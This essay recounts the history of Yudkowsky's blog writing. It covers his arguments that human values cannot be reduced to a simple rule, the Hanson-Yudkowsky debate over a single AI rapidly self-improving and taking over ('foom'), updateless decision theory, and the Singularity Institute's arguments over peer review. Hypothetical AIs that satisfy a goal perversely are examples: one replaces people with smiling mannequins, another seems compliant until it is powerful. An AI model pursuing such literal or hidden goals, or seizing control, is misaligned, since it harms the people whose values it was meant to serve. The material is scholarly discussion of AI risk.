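Each post in a sequence relies on ideas from earlier ones. Yudkowsky called the material "heavily interdependent" in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, where he suggested reading the posts in chronological order and supplied a graph of their dependencies. The titles of two early posts form a single sentence: "Why Truth? And..." and "...What's a Bias, Again?" According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, the first gives three reasons for wanting true beliefs, says that having them means avoiding biases, and refers the reader to the second, which explains what a bias is.

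With this method, Yudkowsky could use an idea that had taken a month to explain and link to the explanation. Readers objected in the comments under each post, and he often addressed their objections in later posts.

His argument that nobody can write down human values as a short rule grew in this way, though it began on SL4. In May 2003 Yudkowsky argued there with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who wanted AIs to value human happiness. Hibbard proposed that experts in human behaviour train an AI to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky replied that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a rule. He wrote that the rule would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins.

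He set out the reasons behind this reply on the blog over more than a year. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from November 2007, explains why human values are so varied. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but animals can't work out what will spread their genes. Instead, they evolved many separate desires that tended to lead to this result, such as those for sweet food, sex and friendship. People now want these things for their own sake, and many use contraception. A programmer therefore can't derive the rest of human values from reproduction or any other single purpose.

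*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from the same month, describes what goes wrong when someone tries to state a wish precisely. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that brings about any outcome its user can describe. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition leaves out something else he cares about. To be safe, the machine would need to share all the values by which he judges outcomes.

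In December Yudkowsky applied this to people who came to him with one simple goal for a superintelligent AI. In his post *Fake Utility Functions* (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes), he told regular readers to expect an anticlimax, because they should have already learned almost all its ideas from his posts since the end of October.

Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal in August 2008, in *Magical Categories*, and pointed out that it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Hibbard had objected that a superintelligence would never mistake a tiny model of a smile for a happy person, since any human can tell them apart. Yudkowsky answered that many different rules fit the same set of training pictures. He told a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others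 on sunny days, and the program had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Similarly, an AI that learned from pictures of smiling people might settle on a rule that tiny models of smiles also satisfied.

The last step, *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), considered an AI with all human values but one. Without the human dislike of boredom, for example, such an AI might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

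That last post makes a bold claim with an odd example, and most of the reasons for the claim are in posts written more than a year earlier. Together, the posts make a good case that the simple rules people had suggested would fail, and they give an evolutionary reason to expect other simple rules to fail too. They are weaker against Hibbard's suggestion that a machine could learn the right distinctions from examples. Yudkowsky showed that it might learn the wrong ones, but how often that happens depends on the learning system, and he had only stories as evidence.

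### The debate over "foom"

Hanson thought machines might transform the economy very quickly, but did not believe a single AI would take over the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, using the word "foom" for an intelligence explosion. The main part of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains 27 posts by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, two by Carl Shulman and one by the economist James Miller.

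Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another and to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the innovation would have to be on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains.

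Hanson compared UberTool to the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if any team could have pulled far ahead of its competitors as UberTool did, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AIs should be any different.

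Yudkowsky's main answer was that Engelbart's tools had hardly changed the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. However many doublings followed, they would all happen within 36 months of the start. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would probably either die away or run out of control rather than settle into steady growth. He expected the change to take weeks or hours and to happen in one place.

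Hanson replied that this sort of mathematics leaves out diminishing returns. If each doubling in the example takes more than twice as much work as the one before, the doublings come more and more slowly. He expected the first machines with human-level ability to be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. With emulations as workers, the world economy might double in a week to a month instead of about 15 years. But many firms would own emulations, copy one another's improvements and trade, so no single project would get far ahead.

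Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement, but they did identify what they disagreed about. As he wrapped up in December, Hanson complained that the discussion had taken more time than he could spare. In one of his last posts, he estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario needed about 60 doublings of an AI's ability in roughly a week, or one every three hours, far more than AI researchers or growth economists would predict. Yudkowsky wrote in his closing statement that most critics doubted the change would be fast, but Hanson doubted that it would be local.

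Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his side in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Blogging made it easy to clear up misunderstandings, as in one exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky that could have taken a year in a journal. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race will beat the others, and wrote that people who feared domination by one competitor were worrying about its "friendliness". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's goals and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than all the others could still be friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the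 list and suggested more, many of which Hanson added.

The central question was harder to settle. Yudkowsky suggested that one factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes something it can use to improve itself. He thought this partly explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood it. Yudkowsky's full answer about Engelbart came some 20 posts later, after both men had raised several other subjects. An editor might have asked Yudkowsky to define the term before continuing. Kaj Sotala's later summary of the debate for the book ran to 57 pages.

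Muehlhauser objected that paragraphs in the debate can be read in several ways and cite nothing. The complaint about citations is a little too strong, since Hanson linked to Engelbart's 1962 report when he discussed it, but many of the links lead only to other posts on the same blog. MIRI added further citations for the 2013 edition. The exchange about friendliness is the best reply to the complaint about ambiguity, because the reader most likely to spot an ambiguity got the author to fix it. But blogging doesn't guarantee such corrections, and someone who came to the debate years later could not ask what "recursivity" meant. The book also left most of the readers' comments on the website, although Hanson had found many of their answers to his first question thoughtful.

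### LessWrong and updateless decision theory

LessWrong opened in February 2009. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there to give it some content, and he finished the Sequences that April. Members could vote on one another's posts and comments, and anyone with enough votes could publish. The institute also advertised for volunteers there. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* included a request for people to write journal papers on AI risk.

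During the 2008 discussion about the book, a reader asked who still read three-year-old posts on the popular blog Boing Boing. To keep the Sequences from being forgotten, LessWrong's members went through them again in order, with a new discussion page for each post. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Why I'm Blooking*, posted one of these pages nearly four years after the original post, and the page drew no comments.

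Members also did original research on the site, most notably in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called "counterfactual mugging", in which a being that is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. On heads, the being gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the being asks you for $100.

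Paying now loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that changes its mind once it sees the coin will do worse on average than one that sticks to the better policy.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his early work on digital money, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, proposing a theory that handles this case. He wrote that he had combined ideas from the site with some of his own because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his timeless decision theory. Dai treated the agent as a program that takes everything it has seen and remembers as input and must return an output.

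Under most decision theories, an agent updates its probabilities based on what it has seen and then picks the best action. Dai's program skips the update, which is why his proposal became known as updateless decision theory. It keeps its original probabilities for all the ways the world might be, calculates what would happen across all of them if it returned each possible output to this input, and chooses the output with the highest average value. In Nesov's puzzle, the being's prediction depends on what this same program does, so a program given "tails" as input weighs the $100 it would lose against the $10,000 it would get if the coin had landed heads, and it pays.

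Dai corrected his theory in another post in February 2010. His example was an agent with two copies, numbered 1 and 2, that can't communicate. Each chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Under the original theory, the agent picks the best output for each number separately, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer A unless it knows that copy 2 will choose B. In the new version, the agent picks one plan for every possible input, such as "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and both copies follow it.

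The site's members had gone from a puzzle to a revised theory in 11 months, about as long as a philosophy journal might take to referee a single paper. A decision theorist who read only journals would not have known that the theory existed. Its details were still unsettled. Dai's program needed a way to judge how the world would turn out if it gave each possible answer, and he left this to a "mathematical intuition" that he did not specify.

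### The books that followed

Yudkowsky did not keep to his 2008 timetable. He was writing two books on rationality in February 2011, when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute's staff. In March 2015 MIRI released Yudkowsky's (2015) *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an e-book of more than 300 of the original posts, under a licence that let anyone copy it for non-commercial use. In the preface he wrote that he had made a mistake by not writing the posts to help people in their everyday lives. He now thought that the hard part of learning to reason well was practising it, and that he had mostly taught theory.

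In September 2025 the commercial publisher Little, Brown released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, a goal Yudkowsky had set in 2008 for his popular book on rationality. The 2025 book is about the danger of superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares make their case to general readers without first teaching them how to think.

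## The case for bypassing academic peer review

Yudkowsky wrote for the public partly to find researchers and donors. In 2011 and 2012, the Singularity Institute's staff and readers argued about whether he and his colleagues should also write for academic journals.

Luke Muehlhauser argued both sides within a few weeks. In March 2011, before he became an intern at the institute, he posted advice on LessWrong about how it could get into journals and why it should try. In April he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* ("SIAI" was the institute's abbreviation). The post gave four reasons, each in a sentence: articles on websites had attracted more attention and done more good than journal articles; journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise; journals were biased against new ideas; and the institute could more easily work with academics who already published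 in journals. A reader asked for a version as thorough as his March advice, and Muehlhauser said he probably wouldn't write one.

That December, soon after Muehlhauser became executive director, a LessWrong user asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". He answered in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the institute should publish more research, but mostly as blog posts and working papers.

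In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong member, posted an essay there listing eleven faults of academic papers as a way to discuss Friendly AI. She accepted that people might have other reasons to write them, such as prestige. By then Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts, and he answered her point by point.

### The readers who mattered

In the comments on Muehlhauser's March advice, Yudkowsky argued that if he put a paper in a philosophy journal so that academics could talk about it without losing face, he would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas, including the philosophers. Muehlhauser had pointed him to a paper by the philosopher David Sobel on what people would want if they were fully informed, which is close to the question behind *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky looked in it for usable details and gave up after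 a couple of pages.

He suggested that the institute could ignore anything philosophers had written for one another. In his view, it needed to reach the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. He called these "the only two constituencies we care about" and considered philosophy journals at best a roundabout way to reach them. He also saw little value in a moral theory that nobody could express in terms of natural facts, because nobody could turn it into a program. And he worried that if Friendly AI became an academic subject, people would earn prestige by writing papers that were hard to read.

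Several readers said the philosophy papers they knew were clear. Muehlhauser found journal philosophy easier to follow than *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky agreed that his essay needed rewriting and that Bostrom, who published in journals, wrote clearly.

Muehlhauser's other reply was stronger. He said that AGI researchers read refereed journals such as *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, and that useful work on decision theory was scattered across philosophy journals. Even if Yudkowsky was right about his audience, he might still need journals to reach part of it. Yudkowsky's objection applies best to papers by philosophers for philosophers, and Muehlhauser later added a note to his post saying he had really meant cognitive science journals.

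Vance made a similar point about fame. Many people outside medicine have heard of John Ioannidis's paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, but few know his earlier paper on whether genetic studies hold up when other scientists repeat them, which by her count had more citations (over 1,300). She concluded that papers carry prestige only within a small part of society. Muehlhauser replied that the institute cared an unusual amount about that part.

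### Time and money

In the video, Muehlhauser explained why the institute's staff should not work like academics. Academics need journal articles to win tenure, but the staff did not want tenure. They wanted to solve hard problems quickly, and publishing in a journal would add between four months and two years. He also said that authors spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences after they have written down all the main ideas, time they could spend on new ideas. The delay seemed especially bad to people who thought they were in a race. The institute had told GiveWell in February 2011 that its mission was ultimately to make sure that someone built a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one.

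Vance compared publishing to releasing software. She argued that ideas build on earlier ideas, so the time between releases determines how soon an author can get feedback, fix mistakes and start on the next thing. As a recent example, she cited a long critique of the institute that Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had answered at similar length about three weeks later. By contrast, a graduate student had just told her about work that took hundreds of hours over a full year to get published.

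Readers of the April post asked how much of this cost came from publishing in a journal. An author has to research and write an article wherever it appears, so the relevant figure is the extra work of making it suitable for a journal, which Muehlhauser's post did not give. One reader also defended the extra work, saying that in their experience referees return a pretty good paper with a detailed list of criticisms, and it has usually become a really good one by the time the journal prints it.

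By 2012 Muehlhauser had answers to most of his own complaints. He told Vance that the institute usually put a paper on its website as soon as it was written, so readers did not have to wait months for the publisher to release it. Graduate students put up with repeated revisions because their careers depend on their advisers or on particular journals. The institute's researchers were free of that pressure, and would not publish in a journal that wanted 30 hours of changes that did not improve the paper.

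Little remains of the argument from delay, since an author can post a preprint and submit it to a journal on the day it is finished. Journal publication still takes working hours, including time spent reading the literature. In March Muehlhauser had conceded that the institute's researchers moved faster because they weren't reading "hundreds of mostly useless papers". But skipping the literature also has drawbacks. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cited nobody, and in it Yudkowsky introduced the terms "spread" and "muddle" for what Muehlhauser said a philosopher would call uncertainty and inconsistency.

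### Finding errors without referees

Researchers who skip peer review need another way to catch mistakes, and some academics thought open discussion could do it. In *Waste papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hoped that the internet would do away with both printed journals and papers themselves. Researchers would instead keep a permanent record of the kind of discussion co-authors have before writing a paper. One thinks she can prove something, another raises a difficult case, and she suggests a repair. Aaronson believed that such a discussion would end up as reliable as a paper if the participants were serious researchers. He also pointed out that Alan Turing corrected errors in his famous 1936 paper on computable numbers a year later, and asked whether anyone would think less of Turing if he had left them in.

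Muehlhauser's example was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, the mathematician who later commented on MIRI's first result, put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. The first comment came seven hours later, from a mathematician in British Columbia who suggested an easier version of the problem. A high-school teacher in Arizona added a thought, and Terence Tao, who like Gowers had won the Fields Medal, joined in. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem that included his original one. Muehlhauser said that much the same had happened, more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and LessWrong's members proposed solutions.

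The comparison with Gowers's project is weaker than it looks, because his contributors had a precise problem to solve and could usually tell a proof from a mistake. Their blog discussion replaced the private part of the research, but they still wrote up the result as an ordinary paper, which the *Annals of Mathematics* refereed and published in 2012.

Readers of the April post argued about a case that seems to support Muehlhauser's argument better. One had quoted a speaker at a sceptics' conference who said that unpublished work might be correct but was not science. Another brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces that had been open for about a century. Perelman posted his proof on a public preprint server in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. If that wasn't science, the reader wrote, then being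 correct mattered more than being scientific.

Others replied that refereed accounts of the proof had appeared by then in a book and a journal, though other mathematicians had written them. The Clay Mathematics Institute waited until 2010 to offer Perelman its prize because its rules required a published, peer-reviewed solution to stand unchallenged for some years. One reader objected that a single remarkable exception could not refute a general rule, since hardly any work found only on a preprint server is comparable to Perelman's. Someone answered that hardly any journal papers are comparable either, and that many of them are wrong. A mathematician in the discussion replied that he thought most published papers in his own field were correct.

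They then asked whether anyone would have read the proof if Perelman had been unknown. One reader thought so and cited Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, who wrote to only three mathematicians before one recognised his talent. Another wondered how many people with similar talent had given up before anyone recognised it.

Perelman's proof shows that work can be correct, and that experts can come to accept it, without a journal approving it first. But he was already a respected geometer with a precise claim, and specialists spent years checking the details. In 2011 the institute had no specialists waiting to read its work, and much of that work was informal argument about how a future AI would behave, which nobody can check line by line. The institute could do without referees only if it found other expert readers, and there were few of them.

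### Strange ideas and cautious referees

In his April post and again in the video, Muehlhauser complained that reviewers were biased and disliked anything that sounded weird. Vance attributed this to the narrow track of academic careers, which people seldom rejoin after leaving. Tenure is supposed to free academics to work on whatever they like, but only a small and shrinking share have it, and they got it by staying on the track. She thought ideas like the Singularity would not get far among people selected this way.

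She also thought journals judged papers badly, rejecting good ones and letting obvious errors through. At most journals, the referees knew who the author was. This favours people from famous universities, and the institute's authors mostly had no university affiliation. This last complaint applies less to philosophy, where journals usually hide the author's name.

Another LessWrong commenter blamed the number of people who have to agree. He said Einstein needed only one journal editor to think a paper was good, but a modern author in practice has to convince every referee. As an invented example, suppose each expert independently has a 30% chance of liking a strange paper. If an author can approach three editors and any one of them can accept the paper, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the author has to please all three referees at one journal, it is 0.3³, or less than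 3%.

A reader replied that referees do not have a veto. When they disagree, the editor decides, and may ask for more opinions. If two favourable reports out of three are enough, the paper's chance at one journal rises to about 22%, and its chance of being accepted by one of three such journals, tried in turn, is 52%. With these numbers, cautious referees delay strange papers more than they exclude them, because each attempt can take months.

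Muehlhauser similarly told Vance that plenty of journals would probably take the kind of paper the institute wrote, and that some already had. He and Bostrom had written one for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He thought the magazine might reject it as too philosophical, partly because they did not have room to answer all the common objections. In that case, they might publish it somewhere else. He agreed that academic venues limit what an author can say, but said the institute put only some of its ideas into papers and could discuss the rest elsewhere.

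An experimental psychologist who was thinking of working with the Center for Applied Rationality considered academic conformity more of a benefit than a flaw. He wrote that academics need some defence against cranks, although conformity also makes life harder for people with good ideas far from the mainstream.

Vance and Muehlhauser described a real tendency, but neither named a paper on Friendly AI that a journal had rejected for being too strange. Bill Hibbard had published his proposal for superintelligent machines in a refereed journal years earlier. The institute seems to have submitted so little before 2011 that nobody could know how journals would respond.

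### Where people found the work

The first reason on Muehlhauser's April list was reach. Yudkowsky's essays and the preprints on Bostrom's website seemed to have had more readers and more influence than journal articles. Vance added that journals commonly charged $30 or more per article, and a serious project might need dozens or hundreds. She also argued that most academic books had print runs of a few hundred copies, fewer than the views an average LessWrong post received. Although she had studied mathematics at university, she could not understand even the titles of most new papers in the subject.

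One reader of the April post reported that a doctoral student at Rutgers, which has one of the world's leading philosophy departments, had named *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration for his dissertation, alongside works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Yudkowsky's treatise had reached the student without being published in a journal. The reader still wanted the institute to publish in mainstream venues.

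Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's preprints are a poor argument for avoiding journals, because many of them presumably went on to appear in one. Posting a paper online doesn't stop the author from submitting it to a journal. A mathematician added that people in his field were somewhat more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had accepted it, and Muehlhauser agreed. Journal acceptance may therefore have brought in some of the readers Muehlhauser credited to the website.

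In 2012 Muehlhauser told Vance that the institute and FHI put all their papers online for this reason, and that far more people read them there than in the journals. Her figures for print runs were also misleading, because a few hundred university libraries can serve many readers. But when he claimed that it was easier to get people to read a paper than the Sequences, she pointed out that the Sequences were vastly longer, and he dropped the point. A fair test would compare a paper with blog posts of the same length.

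They also disagreed about whether papers change anyone's mind. Vance could not remember a paper that had convinced her of an informal philosophical argument, though books and blog posts had. Muehlhauser was asking people who worked on threats to human survival how they had become interested. He said many had been "hugely influenced" by Yudkowsky's two book chapters or by *Astronomical Waste*, a paper in which Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of human extinction matters far more than speeding up technological progress. When Vance asked for names, he gave Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, and said he had not yet asked the others for permission. This is thin evidence, but Vance's only evidence against it was her own experience.

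### Working through established academics

The last reason in the April post was that the institute could collaborate with academics, and "greatly influence" them, instead of competing with them for space in journals. Carl Shulman was already doing this. He could contribute ideas and criticism and leave the submission to an established academic, who would know the literature and the style that journals expect, and whose record would make editors take the paper seriously. A few such papers might be enough. A commenter on Vance's essay argued that once an idea has entered academic discussion, other people can cite it and develop it without the institute's help.

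A reader of the April post thought that Shulman had co-authored some of these papers, which would mean the institute was publishing in journals. Muehlhauser said that Shulman was usually named in the acknowledgements, but agreed that co-authorship would count "in a sense". Someone else proposed a division of labour in which FHI wrote for journals and the Singularity Institute didn't.

This was probably the most practical argument for staying out of journals, but it fits badly with Yudkowsky's claim that the institute could ignore what academics wrote for one another, because there is no need to influence people who write journal articles unless the articles matter. The approach also made the institute's work hard to see, since a donor can learn very little about the staff's ability from an acknowledgement in someone else's paper. In the February 2011 interview, GiveWell said it had little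 sense of whether the institute had the right team, and that impressive achievements such as publications, patents or commercial products would help persuade it.

### Unwilling or unable?

In a comment on Muehlhauser's March advice, a reader said that an institute so keen to be taken seriously by academics should already be publishing in journals. Yudkowsky cited a lack of people to write the papers, rather than any concern about audiences or referees. "Simply put, we don't have anyone who can except Carl Shulman and myself," he wrote. He was busy with a book, and he wasn't sure that papers on this subject were Shulman's highest priority. He said the institute might be able to hire a professor to supervise a younger researcher who would write them, but that this wouldn't be easy either.

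In 2007 Yudkowsky said that a paper took him four months of full-time work, which may have understated his difficulty with academic writing. In 2012 Muehlhauser told Vance that Yudkowsky found it very difficult to write in an organised way with references to related work, and that his papers still read like long blog posts.

In February 2011, the institute told GiveWell that it was pushing to publish in traditional academic journals, to challenge itself and gain prestige. Shulman and Anna Salamon were trying to place the group's ideas wherever they might fit. The staff blamed their thin record on changes of direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had worked on his programming language, Flare, and then decided it was the wrong problem.

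Muehlhauser's video also suggests that a shortage of writers, and not only a preference for blogging, kept the institute from publishing more papers. He estimated that it had "something like 30-40 papers just waiting to be written", for which someone had already done the thinking, and he asked several times for people who could write them up. His promotion had made the shortage worse by taking him away from research. A reader replied that the institute had shown little evidence of solving any hard problems. The reader thought its best evidence was Yudkowsky's draft on timeless decision theory, which would benefit from the rigour of submission to a journal. Muehlhauser answered, "I couldn't agree more." He said that he talked almost non-stop to his colleagues about the need to publish, and that the lack of published research was a decent candidate for the real reason many people rejected the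 institute.

Secrecy was a separate reason for not publishing. When GiveWell suggested patents and commercial products as ways to prove the team's ability, the staff answered that knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous, because it might help someone else build an unfriendly AI first. GiveWell thought they could at least develop something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. Muehlhauser hoped for a technical textbook on Friendly AI, but in the video he made a similar exception for instructions for building a dangerous AI. He compared them to the recipe for a lethal airborne virus, which no responsible scientist would publish. In 2012 he admitted to Vance that outsiders would not be impressed to hear of work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff "that we can never tell you about".

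Some readers of the video's transcript argued that the institute needed to show good research to attract money and talent, but might have to hide the research that would impress people most. Muehlhauser doubted that most of the work was too dangerous to release. Another reader suggested that the institute could make its published work especially rigorous, so that outsiders would have some reason to trust the work it kept private.

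Secrecy can explain why some results were never published, but not why the institute posted so much online without sending it to referees, since public blog posts are far more accessible than journal articles.

The record suggests that the institute bypassed peer review more because it lacked people who could write papers than because it had a settled objection. It said it wanted journal articles before Muehlhauser gave his reasons against them, it had a large backlog of unwritten papers afterwards, and its refereed output rose in 2012 under a director who knew how to write such papers. But the arguments against journals were more than excuses. Vance objected to papers for reasons unrelated to the institute's staffing, and Yudkowsky had been asking people to judge his work without regard to credentials since 2001.

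The shortage was also partly the institute's own choice. According to the rough figures it gave GiveWell, it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. It had no immediate plans for more money. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year while he worked on two books about rationality. The institute could probably have afforded someone with academic training to turn its ideas into papers if it had thought this more urgent than the books.

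## The case for publishing in refereed journals

In March 2011, Luke Muehlhauser advised the Singularity Institute to publish in philosophy journals. He had never published in one himself, mostly because he had never tried. He had recently quit his IT job to become a visiting fellow at the institute, and he was working on a paper and a book about Friendly AI. He estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics. He thought that on the most important issues, machine ethicists had not yet caught up to where Yudkowsky was in about 2001. Muehlhauser partly blamed the institute. It was more than ten years old and had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, so people who might have used its ideas were unlikely to come across them.

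### Five reasons

Muehlhauser expected journal articles to help in five ways. Donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would find the institute more credible. Its views would look less like those of a cult. The staff would spend less time answering basic questions. Clever people elsewhere might make progress on Friendly AI. And the articles would attract criticism, and the valid criticism would help the institute improve its ideas.

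The point about donors had some support, since GiveWell had named publications a month earlier among the achievements that might win it over.

Muehlhauser wanted short papers that answered basic questions in ordinary academic language, with references. His example was the question of why programmers couldn't just tell an AI to make people as happy as possible. Yudkowsky had been answering versions of it since his argument with Bill Hibbard in 2003, but anyone who asked it in 2011 had to read dozens of blog posts and articles that depended on one another and used unfamiliar terms.

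Muehlhauser named Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in machine ethics, as someone who might help. He suggested that Lokhorst might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might have decided not to spend time on work that had not passed a journal's review, but he was guessing about what kept academics away. A reader who supported Muehlhauser's post was more interested in the criticism that journals would bring, and asked how else the institute would test its ideas.

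Some readers took the post as an ultimatum. Muehlhauser added a note saying that it was only a recommendation and that many of the staff probably wanted to publish already. The institute had spent its money on mathematicians and fundraisers, and as far as he could tell, nobody there had trained mainly in philosophy.

### Getting a paper accepted

In the practical part of the post, Muehlhauser passed on advice from published philosophers. The easiest way into a journal was to be a respected academic at a major university, or to find a co-author who was one. Anyone else had to learn how philosophers write, and he thought the only way to do that was to read hundreds of articles. Writers should say which question they are answering, how others had answered it, and why the world needs another answer. They could propose new terms, but only after explaining the existing ones.

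Muehlhauser advised authors to write about three drafts, then send the paper to the philosophers whose work it discusses. He expected most of them to read it, because philosophers get far less attention than scientists and like it when people engage with their work. Their comments would probably arrive within a month or two. He advised newcomers to submit next to a less prestigious journal, work up to ones like *Minds and Machines*, and only later try the *Journal of Philosophy* or *Noûs*, without much hope of acceptance.

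Muehlhauser admitted that this was a slog, and suggested that people with good ideas find a partner who enjoyed reading the literature. For his own paper, he had downloaded every article he could find under about ten keywords, skimmed them all, and gone back to the ones that mattered. Volunteers with access to a university library could do the downloading. But he was sceptical of a reader's suggestion that people each write up one concept, because so few of them could write like a philosopher.

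### Rewriting *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

To show what a journal would require, Muehlhauser imagined going back to 2004 and writing Yudkowsky's essay of that year with him for a journal. The essay proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

Researchers writing for a journal would begin by placing their paper in a field. The question of how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically had no agreed name. Writers had called it "artificial morality" and "computational ethics", and Yudkowsky called it "Friendly AI". Muehlhauser estimated that only about two dozen works on it existed in 2004, so the researchers could cite most of them, pick a name and explain what they meant by it.

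They would then drop the word "volition". In the essay's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Philosophers would say that he wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and that he is wrong about the means. They call what he would choose if he knew the facts his "informed desire". Muehlhauser saw no reason to invent another term, and said a journal would expect the authors to choose one version of the existing vocabulary and cite the people who use it.

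The choice of version affects what the AI would do. In one version, what is good for Fred is what he would want for himself if he knew everything. In another, which the philosopher Peter Railton defended in the 1980s, it is what a fully informed Fred would want for the real, ignorant Fred. A Fred who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopaedia, but he might well want the real Fred to have one. In the diamond case, both versions give box B, so Yudkowsky's example does not show which he meant.

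Muehlhauser's most serious complaint was that Yudkowsky used "extrapolate" to mean two different things. The first is correcting a mistake about means, as in the example of the boxes, where Fred wants the diamond both before and after the correction. The second is changing what a person wants as an end. For example, someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love running for its own sake. Muehlhauser cited research on how the brain's reward signals could turn a desire for a means into a desire for an end. People who have "grown up farther together", in the essay's phrase, may change in the same way, since living with others changes what they care about.

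Separating the two meanings reveals a gap in the essay's argument. Handing Fred the wrong box would not help him, because he has made a mistake and would thank anyone who corrected it. But suppose that a Fred who had grown up longer with other people would find diamonds vulgar and want the money to go to a hospital. The real Fred has made no mistake about the boxes or the diamond, so an AI that gives his diamond to the hospital needs some other justification. A referee would probably have asked for it. Yudkowsky could reply that the AI also considers what kind of person Fred wishes he were, but this helps only if Fred wishes he didn't care about diamonds.

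A journal would also expect evidence about human desires. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience strongly supported Yudkowsky's claim that these desires are complicated, but Yudkowsky had mostly appealed to readers' intuitions. Muehlhauser recommended the work of Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist known for showing that the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately. That finding raises the question of whether people would enjoy being given what they want.

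### Sobel's objection

The rewritten paper would have to answer known objections to theories of informed desire. David Sobel, the philosopher whose work Yudkowsky had tried and given up on, raised several in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One is that a person needs to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly, but some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what the wider society offers. Someone who already knows modern city life cannot find out what that person's life is like from the inside, because she would bring her knowledge of city life to it.

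She could perhaps forget the city, live the Amish life, and then get all her memories back. Sobel doubted that this would help. She might react to so many memories at once with shock rather than judgement, and different ways of informing her might lead to different preferences. There may be no single "fully informed" person whose opinion settles which life is better for her.

Yudkowsky's proposal avoids some of this because it doesn't require people to have full information, only more than they have now. It can also handle disagreement between a person's possible informed selves. Suppose an AI works out what a young Amish woman would want after learning about the world in 1,000 different ways, and she wants to leave her community in half of them and stay in the other half. Under a theory that defines what is good for her, one group has to be right. Yudkowsky's AI would instead record a high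 "spread", his measure of how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, and would have little reason to act for her either way.

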